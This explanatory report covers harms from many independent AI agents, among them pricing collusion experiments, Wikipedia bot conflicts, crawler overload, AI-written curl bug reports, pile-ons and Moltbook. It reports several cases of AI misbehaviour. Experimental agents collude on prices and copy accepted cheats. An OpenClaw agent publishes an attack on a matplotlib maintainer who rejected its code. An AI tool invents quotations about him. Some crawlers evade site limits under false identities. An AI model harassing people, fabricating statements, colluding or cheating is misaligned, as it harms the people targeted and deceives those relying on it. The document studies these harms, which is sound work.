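Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than its test agents, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. But it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Using different models seems to help only somewhat. Across all of Lee's markets, mixed groups of sellers captured 31% of the monopoly gain and single-model groups 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with one seller from each provider was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Lee also describes a test in *Institutional AI* (2026) in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different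 providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Hu and colleagues found that agents running on small open models induced cheating in stronger commercial models.

Differences in context may matter more, but there is less evidence about them. When Fish and colleagues gave two rivals different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. Vaid's results are more encouraging, because cheating carried over much less when a fresh agent took over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Strangers' agents don't share a conversation, so bad habits might not spread far between them unless they can see one another's work.

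Separate principals are the hardest condition to reproduce in the laboratory. The pricing agents come closest, because each works for a different company and gains at its rivals' expense. Vaid's agents worked in teams on the same problem, and an agent might be less willing to copy a stranger than a teammate. The overload results depend least on these conditions, because agents can cause congestion without being similar or trusting each other.

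The most useful experiment for the café case would give several hundred assistants the same video and request, but give each one a different user's history and settings. Researchers could then count how many assistants write to the owner and how many messages each sends, and measure how much these counts change when the assistants run on several models instead of one.

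## Observed overload and conflict among bots on the open web

On the open web, unrelated people run programs in the same place, a situation laboratory experiments can only imitate. But researchers usually see only the traces, such as edit histories and server logs, and have to infer what each program was for. Two studies of Wikipedia's editing bots reached nearly opposite conclusions from the same kind of records.

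### Wikipedia's editing bots

Volunteers run hundreds of bots on Wikipedia, mostly for chores such as fixing links and undoing vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues looked for conflict between these bots in 13 language editions over the site's first ten years. They counted *reverts*, which are edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the article.

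Over a decade on English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people about three times. Among pairs with at least one revert between them, both members had reverted each other in 46% of bot pairs, compared with 9% of human pairs. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built with good intentions can end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because volunteers create them individually and have no formal way to coordinate.

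The paper also gives reasons for caution. Bots edit far more than people do, and only 0.2% of their edits reverted another bot, compared with 7.9% of people's edits that reverted another person. Most of the supposed disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikidata, a central database, took over those links in 2013, so the researchers believed the conflict had since ended.

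Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that there had been much conflict between the bots. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. Half of the reverts came more than two months after the original edit, which is slower than one would expect in a conflict. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never responded on that article.

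The two studies counted different things, which helps explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that bots often revert each other. Suppose one bot undoes another's edit to the article on Estonia, and a year later the second bot undoes the first one's edit to the article on Niels Bohr. Tsvetkova and colleagues would count those reverts as mutual. Geiger and Halfaker looked for responses on the same page, where a real dispute over content would show up. Their data also include the move to Wikidata in 2013, when bots removed huge numbers of old links, which probably raised the share of reverts with no response.

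Geiger and Halfaker then read individual cases. In one from 2009, an editor changed the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and another editor later changed it back. Wikipedia uses pages called redirects to forward readers from alternative titles to the right article. After the first change, a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to point to the new title. After the second, DarknessBot pointed it back to the old title, which counted as a revert because it restored the earlier version. Both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the human editors over the dash.

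To estimate how many of the reverts were real conflicts, Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by edit summary and checked random samples by hand. Fixing redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. In March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks, but this was an approved job to remove links that Wikidata had made redundant. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflicts, and at most 4%.

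Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and one worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, so they may have been inclined to think well of its bots. But they published their data and code, and anyone can check the redirect cases in the public edit histories.

They did find some real conflicts. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, kept restoring the deleted part. The two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations, and 396 times across 15 articles. As with the fly book on Amazon, this was feedback between two rules that neither owner wanted. CyberBot II's edit summaries described its deletions as rescued sources,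 so edit summaries can mislead. Its owner fixed the bug after other editors complained.

Two bots that undo each other's work aren't necessarily in conflict, because they may be carrying out successive decisions by people. To tell the difference, an investigator has to know what each bot was for. This is unusually easy to find out on Wikipedia, where bots generally need approval for a specific task and have a known owner, but most of the web has no register of bots' tasks and owners.

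### Why crawlers cost more than readers

A *crawler* is a program that visits web pages one after another and copies their contents. Search engines have long relied on crawlers, and AI companies now use them to collect text and images for training models. Crawlers cause harm mostly through congestion.

The resources a visit uses depend on the page requested. When someone requests a Wikipedia article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy (*caching*) and sends it to the next reader. If 1,000 people in one region read about the same football match, perhaps only the first request has to travel to the Wikimedia Foundation's core data centre, whereas all 1,000 requests have to travel there if a crawler reads 1,000 articles that nobody has opened for months.

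Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots caused at least 65% of the traffic that the core data centre had to serve, but only about 35% of page views. If the two percentages count comparable requests, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need the core data centre.

Having many separate crawlers makes this worse. Each visit leaves a cached copy of the page, which the next crawler can use only if it arrives before the copy expires. Ten companies that crawl the same obscure pages in different months could cause ten times as much work as one company that shared its copy.

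Mueller and colleagues also reported that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Wikimedia staff have since used this figure for bandwidth in general, but the original covers only media files. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of the foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. The surge came from people, but crawlers had used up part of the spare capacity that would normally have absorbed it, so it is hard to say that either group alone caused the slowdown.

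The foundation may share some of the blame. In a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article, a Wikipedia contributor who writes as HaeB pointed out that the site had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to crawl the site. Mueller replied that crawlers also took material that Wikipedia did offer in bulk. The programmer Simon Willison similarly wrote in April 2025 that there was "really no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when it offers so many bulk downloads. Both sides seem partly right, since a bulk download of media would help careful companies, but a company that uses one crawler for the whole web has little reason to treat Wikipedia differently.

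Smaller sites have the same problem and less equipment to handle it. In April 2025, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, which run online archives of research papers. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports that over 90% of the 66 institutions that responded encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week, and that many experienced disruption. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* mentions slowdowns and outages, but notes that people often only assume these crawlers collect data for AI. Institutions with problems were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but not that 90% of all repositories have it.

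These figures are from spring 2025, and neither source separates crawlers that collect training data from agents that open pages to answer a user's question. The two could affect a site differently. An agent that looks up today's news will probably request the same popular pages as human readers, and those pages are already cached. An agent that researches an obscure subject could open dozens of rarely read pages where a person would have opened three. Wikimedia's 65% covers all automated traffic, so it doesn't measure how much of the load comes from AI agents acting for individual users.

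### Crawlers and the three tests

A slowdown caused by many companies crawling the same site passes all three tests. The companies want the pages, so they gain nothing from an outage. No one directs all the crawlers, and they affect one another only through the site they share.

In other cases, a single company is responsible. The newsletter article *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable* reports that OpenAI's crawlers visited Triplegangers, a shop that sells 3D models, so often in January 2025 that its website went down. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this, but it ran all the crawlers and could have slowed them down, so this wasn't harm from uncoordinated agents.

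One company may make several independent decisions to crawl a site. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides, Petrillo and Müller, two of the foundation's product managers, note that several teams in a large company may collect the same data without the company having a full view of its own traffic. Newer companies often don't understand the burden their crawling puts on the site. Willison reported that Eric Holscher of Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, complained in 2024 that AI crawlers were downloading content "seemingly without basic checks". These problems look more like carelessness than malice.

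But some operators are more than careless. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers visit links that the site has explicitly excluded, ignore its published rules for bots, get around download rate limits, or use a false identity. This doesn't show that the operators want an outage, so the harm may still be unintended. But evading a limit suggests that the operator knew about it, which weakens the excuse that they didn't know the site objected.

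Disguise also makes the test of direction harder to apply. If crawlers can pretend to be one another or pass as ordinary browsers, a site's staff may not know whether 50 companies are visiting or one company is using 50 names. Wikimedia's staff found much of their bot traffic by noticing that it didn't run the pages' JavaScript, which a browser normally would. This method can separate programs from people, but it doesn't reveal who owns the programs.

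### Bug reports to the curl project

Software projects have faced a flood of submissions that is closer to the café case, because each one needs a person's attention. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Anyone can report a security flaw to its maintainers. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's lead maintainer, writes that the project received three or four such reports a week in September 2025 and that a security team of seven assessed them.

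By then, many people were using AI to write reports, hoping for the reward that curl paid for genuine flaws. Some reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. Seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. Stenberg had asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banning people didn't work either, since they could open new accounts. The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026.

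The false reports then largely disappeared, but the total number of reports grew. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. By May, the project was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In October, about ten a day arrived for several days in a row (Stenberg, weekly email, 24 October 2026). That same week, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that people had used AI to some extent in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

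Better reports made the work harder for maintainers, who can dismiss an invented crash fairly quickly but need hours or days to assess a plausible flaw, according to Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). At four hours each, the three or four reports a week in 2025 would take 12 to 16 hours a week. Ten reports a day would take 40 hours a day, full-time work for five people before anyone fixes anything. Stenberg also quotes a similar example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000.

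Curl's experience suggests that more capable AI may not solve the problem by itself. More accurate reports ended the time wasted on fabricated flaws but increased the congestion. The maintainers can't ignore the reports, because some describe real flaws that would put users at risk. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded", and announced that the project would handle less serious reports in public from 26 October so that more people could help.

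The reports also show signs of correlation. Several people run the same tools on curl's code, and the project receives detailed duplicates that Stenberg thinks people would not have written independently without AI. Reports can have a common trigger too, because when curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers immediately give them to their AI models to look for similar mistakes. Stenberg doesn't say what share of the reports were duplicates, so we can't estimate how strong the correlation is or how much of the volume of reports would remain without it.

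The flood of reports passes the three tests reasonably well. People send reports to improve the software, earn a reputation or, until February, get paid, and none of these aims requires exhausting the maintainers. Nobody directs the reporters, and most have no need to contact one another. It is less clear how many agents are involved. Some people may have an agent that finds the flaw and submits the report, while others only use a chatbot to write up their findings. curl's experience is strong evidence that many strangers using readily available AI help can overload a venue, but weaker evidence about agents acting on their own.

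In July 2026, curl closed its submission form for the whole month, which gave some idea of how much of the strain came from the reports. Only about one report reached Stenberg, by private email. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to neglected parts of the code. Reports hardly slowed at other projects where he was on the security team, which stayed open, so the relief at curl was not just due to a quiet summer. During the pause, curl had no emergency, but a month is too short to show that closing the form was safe.

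curl is not unusual. In an informal poll by Stenberg in April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The figures for curl are the most detailed, but they mostly come from one maintainer's own account, and the weekly rate varies a lot. In the week to 21 November, the project received only eight reports and confirmed none of them as vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026. Part of that fall may be a change of label, because people were also sending more AI-assisted reports of ordinary bugs.

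Each accurate report can also make curl a little safer. By late November 2026, the project had accepted code from over 200 people that year, more than in any previous year. Many of these contributors had help from AI. New contributors could eventually help handle the reports, but in the short term experienced maintainers have to review their work too.

On 5 November, the curl project received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic's free scanning service, which it had joined after the company found a serious flaw in curl. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. He added them to the public tracker over several days to spare the team, and suspected that other people with similar tools would otherwise have reported the same problems separately. The maintainers would then have had much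 the same work, plus any duplicates, and could not have stopped the reports by leaving a single programme.

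## Harassment and pile-ons without an organiser

The people who overloaded curl's maintainers mostly wanted to help them. In a pile-on, the senders are usually angry, and the target is often one person with no team to help read the messages. Online pile-ons happened long before AI agents existed, sometimes without an organiser.

### How people pile on

The journalist Warzel writes in *What Newsrooms Still Don't Understand About the Internet* that when a large audience descends on one person, the speed and volume of the messages do the most damage. Warzel draws on a 2021 account by the communication researcher Alice Marwick, who interviewed 28 people who had experienced online harassment and nine who worked on safety teams at social platforms.

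Marwick calls the pattern *morally motivated networked harassment*. Someone accuses a person of breaking a moral norm, and an account or community with a large following, the *amplifier*, passes the accusation on. Outraged followers then message the target, and each message also signals to other followers that its sender shares their values. Targets often post less afterwards, or avoid the subject, so the attack enforces the norm whether or not the accusation was fair.

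Marwick interviewed a musician, called Elise in the study, who had criticised a restaurant that advertised its Chinese food as "clean". Large accounts on her side shared the criticism, and she worried that their followers would attack the restaurant's owner. Then hundreds of strangers attacked Elise over several days, mostly calling her a racist. Her posts may have contributed to a pile-on against the owner and set off the one against her, though she directed neither.

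Amplifiers make the test of direction harder to apply. Warzel notes that they sometimes gather a crowd unwittingly but often do it on purpose. An amplifier who writes "look at this idiot" to a million followers gives no instruction, but can probably guess what some of them will do.

The evidence on harassers' motives is more limited than the account suggests. Marwick tried to recruit people who had harassed others but found none, perhaps because such people thought their behaviour was justified and didn't count it as harassment. The evidence on their motives comes instead from targets, safety staff and earlier research.

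People can also believe a message is justified and still mean it to hurt. A person who sends a death threat means to frighten the target, even if they think the target deserves it. Someone who writes "please apologise to the rider" wants a response. Many senders probably fall in between and want the target to feel ashamed. Marwick's account is mainly about insults, slurs and threats, so it only partly fits the café case.

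Suppose 400 of the café owner's 8,000 messages (5%) are threats. Their senders intend harm, and the threats would be harmful even if no other messages arrived. The other 7,600 cause congestion and hide the threats. To report the threats to the police, the owner has to find them among civil messages that would take about 63 hours to read.

### What changes when agents send the messages

The biggest change is probably in the effort of sending a message. If finding an address and writing a message takes five minutes by hand, senders spend about 667 hours on 8,000 messages, ten times as long as the owner needs to read them. If each of the 4,000 viewers instead spends ten seconds instructing an assistant, they spend about 11 hours in total, a sixth of the owner's reading time. Most people who are only mildly annoyed would be put off by five minutes of work but not by ten seconds.

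Agents can also respond almost at once. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that the first comment on a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, typically arrived within 16 seconds. When a human crowd gathers over an evening, a wrongly accused person has some chance to post a correction before most people have written. That chance shrinks if most messages arrive in the first few minutes.

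People get bored and move on, but an assistant told to "get an answer" might write again every day until it gets one. To stop 4,000 such assistants, the owner would have to send 4,000 replies, which would take another 67 hours at a minute each. By then, many of the viewers may have forgotten giving the instruction.

Assistants that share a model may also produce similar wording. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a lot of templated and duplicate text on the network. Similar wording makes messages easier to filter, but it may also convince the owner that someone organised the attack, which is frightening in itself. Assistants that know their users' views and writing style could instead produce quite different messages.

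Neither an assistant nor a person sending a private email can see the other 7,999 emails, but people who post on a public page usually see what others have written. This may or may not restrain them. One person might see 500 complaints and decide that the owner has got the point, while another might join in because 500 people already have, as in a threshold cascade. An assistant that could see the total might do either, depending on its instructions.

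### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model use a computer's files, programs and browser. According to Willison, it submitted a change that might have made matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent replied with a link to the post.

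The post complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh explains in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that he rejected the change because the project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for inexperienced programmers to learn on. The maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway.

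The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, then mostly left it alone. When the agent reported mentions of it or comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", since the lines on either side are denials.

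A file named SOUL.md defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. So even if nobody ordered the attack, we can't tell how much of the agent's combativeness came from a person.

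Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. He bases this partly on the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, where it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody gave an order, because the operator could have sent a message at any point. The operator also can't be verified and had reason to play down their part.

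This case involved only one agent, so it was not a pile-on, whatever the operator's role. The agent had one operator, who could have switched it off but left it running for six days after the attack. If the operator's account is true, the case shows that an agent set up for an ordinary purpose can attack someone without being told to. It provides no evidence that other people's agents would join in.

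However, about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post instead of his. This is a rough count by the person under attack, but it suggests that an agent could make the accusation in Marwick's sequence and people could then join the pile-on.

Then the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had invented the quotations. Shambaugh guesses that the tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and made up something plausible instead. Two AI systems, used by different people for different purposes, had now put false statements about the same person online. This is a real but very small example of uncoordinated harm, although the second error would not have been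 published if anyone had checked the quotations first.

### What researchers saw on Moltbook

MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. The site opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. It soon claimed to have 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found these belonged to only about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. For counting separate principals, the number of human accounts is more relevant than the number of agents.

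Agents wrote a great deal there but rarely held conversations. Zhang and colleagues studied 27,269 agents, which produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Of the 148,273 pairs in which one agent had replied to another, only 4.1% had replied to each other. Almost 89% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a reciprocity rate of 2.9% among 148,335 agents over a month.

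Several teams measured how much of the content was harmful. The company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used an AI model to sort 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That figure says little about harassment:

| Type of post | Share of all posts | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative | 12.88% | Appeals to fear, demands for obedience, excessive flattery |
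| Toxic | 3.7% | Insults, harassment, hate speech |
| Malicious | 1.48% | Scams, attempts to steal passwords or run harmful commands |

The remaining 0.22% had no specific label. 10a Labs warns that its manipulative category, which makes up most of the total, may be too broad. Only the toxic posts resemble harassment, and the agents on Moltbook were presumably targeting mostly other agents. One example is a long post mocking an agent called KingMolt, which had demanded upvotes as pledges of loyalty.

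In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure, classing 10.44% of 44,376 posts from the first few days as toxic. Harmful posts were more common in busy hours. In the busiest hour, which began at 16:00 UTC on 31 January, 66.71% of posts were harmful. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a human crowd in which individual judgement gives way to the mood of the group.

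A simpler explanation is that one account flooded the site. 10a Labs found that an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, at 16:06 that day, with slogans such as "No more humans". Jiang and colleagues identify the same account as the source of 4,535 nearly identical posts, but still treat the peak as possible crowd behaviour. By their count, 3,987 of the 4,634 toxic posts appeared in the same hour. Without that hour, the toxic share drops from 10.44% to under 2%.

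The link between busy hours and harmful posts doesn't depend entirely on the flood. It is about as strong when the hours are compared by rank, which limits the influence of one extreme hour. But the quietest hours, with ten posts or fewer, had almost no harmful posts. Most of those hours came before the site was well known, so spammers may simply have arrived along with everyone else.

Votes on Moltbook are an even worse guide to what agents approve of. Zhang and colleagues report that posts trying to manipulate or hack agents scored, on average, six times as high as other posts. Four posts, with between 586,000 and 731,000 points each, account for more than half of that category's total score. Another post explained how to exploit a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Agents rarely downvoted posts, and *Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that the network had few effective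 ways to correct bad behaviour.

### Li's timing method

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humans. Li used the timing of posts to investigate whether people were behind them. An OpenClaw agent normally checks the site on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, and may post when it does. A person can also tell it to post at any time, which interrupts the regular pattern.

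Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 hours give a value of about 0.05, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 11.7 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.7. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was running by itself and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

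Of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5% fell into the first group and 36.8% into the second, with the rest in between. Li then looked at the accounts that started six viral episodes. Three had irregular timing, one was in the middle range, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous, and Li concludes that the episodes were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

That wording is stronger than the timing evidence supports, which points to a human in three cases out of six. The method is also unreliable for authors with few posts. Three posts have only two gaps between them, so someone posting at random times would look regular at least a third of the time.

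Li checked the method using a site outage of about 44 hours, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that irregular accounts had attentive owners. But an agent that posted exactly every four hours would score about 1.6, which counts as irregular, if one of its eleven gaps was the 44-hour outage. The check is convincing only if the calculation excluded the outage.

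Other evidence supports Li's general point. 404 Media describes a huge amount of human activity on Moltbook posing as AI. Zhang and colleagues found that activity rose and fell with working hours in Europe and North America, and that 13.7% of agents showed signs of sharing an owner with other agents, such as numbered names or duplicate posts. In Li's data, four accounts posting about 12 seconds apart produced 32% of all comments. An apparent crowd on Moltbook may therefore be a few people with many accounts, and a timing test can't detect this if each account keeps to a regular schedule.

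### The nearest evidence to a pile-on by independent agents

None of these studies documents a pile-on in which many people's agents harassed one person. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a target usually can't tell whether software sent the messages, or what kind of software it was.

The largest flood of posts on Moltbook was not aimed at any individual. Agents there could create units of a digital token by publishing posts in a set format. On 9 February, they published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of the day's total. Feng and colleagues found token posts in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. About a third of the 886 posts discussing the flood in such communities complained about it.

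This looks like congestion, since each post was presumably meant to gain tokens, not to bury other people's conversations. But the number of posts doesn't show how many people's agents took part. The flood on 9 February could have come from thousands of owners chasing the same reward or from a few with many accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that what appears to be one operation had already published the same token post 2,411 times under 136 names in the site's first nine days.

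curl's experience is closer in the two respects that matter most, because the senders were independent and the people who received the reports were exhausted. It differs from a pile-on in that the senders weren't hostile, and people often handled at least part of the work themselves.

Feng and colleagues found much less conflict among agents on Moltbook than among people, and agents that met hostile content tended to leave the exchange. But discussions with early conflict were more likely to have conflict later. Hostility may spread between agents, or some subjects may just be contentious from the start.

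Most comments on Moltbook responded to the original post, and few agents replied to each other. A pile-on by similar agents would therefore probably look more like the café's inbox, with many separate messages sent to one target, than a growing quarrel. The agents' reluctance to escalate would then do little to help the target.

Email providers and social platforms are best placed to find a real case. They can see when thousands of accounts contact the same person within an hour, and they may have records of which accounts share an owner and which post through automated tools.

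## Who is morally responsible when each contribution is small

The café owner loses 67 hours to other people's messages, and it is hard to say who is to blame. A short argument seems to show that nobody is:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they caused it and could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. No user, deployer or provider meets that condition for the whole 67 hours.
3. So nobody is to blame.

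The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which support at most the claim that nobody is to blame for *the whole harm*. Someone could still be to blame for part of it, or for not preventing it, depending on what they caused, knew and could change.

### Whether one small act does any harm

People who took part in a large harm often say that it would have been just as bad without them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests this defence with a story about 1,000 torturers. At first, each torturer turns a switch 1,000 times on a machine attached to a different victim. The victim can't notice any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their system so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. It would be absurd if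 this change made the torturers innocent.

Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. His full principle covers only people who know that such acts cause suffering and believe that enough others will join in. The torturers know this, but most of the café's viewers don't, so the principle doesn't condemn those viewers.

In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups. Suppose a torturer's nephew visits on a holiday and presses the button once. Lightning has already supplied part of the current to the machines, so the victims feel just what they would feel if other torturers had supplied it. Parfit thought the source of that earlier current couldn't matter morally. If the nephew acts wrongly, it must be because his own press adds a tiny amount of pain for each of very many people.

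On this view, we should judge each viewer by the difference that their own messages make. Parfit shows that dividing the total harm by the number of people can give the wrong answer about that difference. Suppose five people help to rescue 100 miners when four would be enough. The fifth rescuer saves nobody by staying, so he should leave if he could save ten other people elsewhere. Dividing the 100 lives by five would credit him with 20 and wrongly imply that he should stay.

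Dividing the owner's total reading time by the number of viewers gives the right answer for the café as long as the owner reads every message, because each viewer then adds one minute. If the owner gives up after 1,000 messages and deletes the rest, removing any one viewer's two messages would save no reading time. Parfit's 1988 draft has a similar case, in which someone adds a pint to a cart that is already full of water for thirsty people.

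Even when each viewer adds exactly one minute of reading, some of those minutes do more harm than others. An extra minute is negligible on a quiet afternoon, but on top of an eight-day backlog it may cut into the owner's sleep. The same two emails do more harm because other people are writing too.

### The arithmetic of the hundredth message

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that an act that probably makes no difference can still be wrong, because it has a small chance of making a large one. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that the farm raises one more.

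Suppose that every hundredth message makes a customer's request drop out of sight, so the customer goes elsewhere and the café loses a $60 booking. A viewer who sends two messages has a 2% chance of causing such a loss, which is an expected loss of $1.20. In total, the 8,000 messages cause the café to lose 80 bookings, or $4,800, which is also $1.20 per viewer.

Kagan points out that whether someone made a difference depends on the final total, not the order in which people acted, so we can't attribute the harm only to those who sent each hundredth message. Suppose the total is exactly 8,000. If any one viewer had not taken part, it would have been 7,998, and the café would have lost 79 bookings instead of 80. Each of the 4,000 viewers therefore made a difference of one booking, although the café lost only 80 in total. If another 50 messages had arrived from elsewhere, none of the 4,000 would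 have made any difference. It would be strange for everyone's guilt to depend on those 50 messages. It is fairer to judge the viewers' decisions by the expected loss, because they had to decide without knowing the total.

The calculation is less reliable when the harm happens only once. Suppose the inbox fills up at the 5,000th message and the café then loses all $4,800 of bookings. If every even total up to 8,000 is equally likely, a viewer has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing the loss, and the expected loss is again $1.20. But a viewer who is sure that at least 6,000 messages will arrive has no chance of causing it, so the expected loss is zero, which would give the people who know most about the pile-on the best excuse for joining it.

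Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences. According to Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Budolfson has also argued that if one car trip pushes greenhouse gases past a dangerous level, other people's trips would have done so an instant later without it. This objection is weaker for the café because the messages eventually stop, so one fewer message means a lower total, not just a short delay.

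Nefsky objects more broadly that if the chance of making a difference is tiny, the calculation may imply that nobody acts wrongly, and if the chance is large enough to matter, it implies that too many people do. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who is constantly driving and flying for fun, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Ms. Green's trips produces the same emissions as one of Ms. Lavish's, it does the same expected harm. Similarly, a regular customer who sends the café two questions that day about a birthday party imposes the same $1.20 cost as an angry viewer. To judge the senders, we need to know why they wrote as well as what their messages cost.

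### Harms without a clear trigger

Kagan thinks some act must always trigger the harm. Suppose we ask a torture victim "are you in pain?" at every setting of the machine. The answer is "no" at zero and "yes" at 1,000, so it must change between two neighbouring settings. At least one turn of the switch therefore changes how the victim feels.

Nefsky replied in 2011 that there may be no precise point at which the harm begins. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post that defends Kagan, quotes two of Nefsky's examples. In one, there may be no particular fish whose capture ends a population's ability to replenish itself. In the other, someone raises a voltage in tiny steps, and a meter that shows only whole kilovolts jumps at some point. A small disturbance in the machine probably determines exactly when, so we can't conclude that the last step caused the jump. By the same reasoning,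 a victim's answer could change between two settings without the last turn causing the change.

The blog post answers that only our word "healthy" is vague, while each fish caught makes the population slightly less able to replenish itself. In the meter case, the meter needed some minimum voltage to jump, whatever disturbance occurred, so one of the steps was necessary, even if it wasn't the last. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold, but argues that people may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold might not count as a harm.

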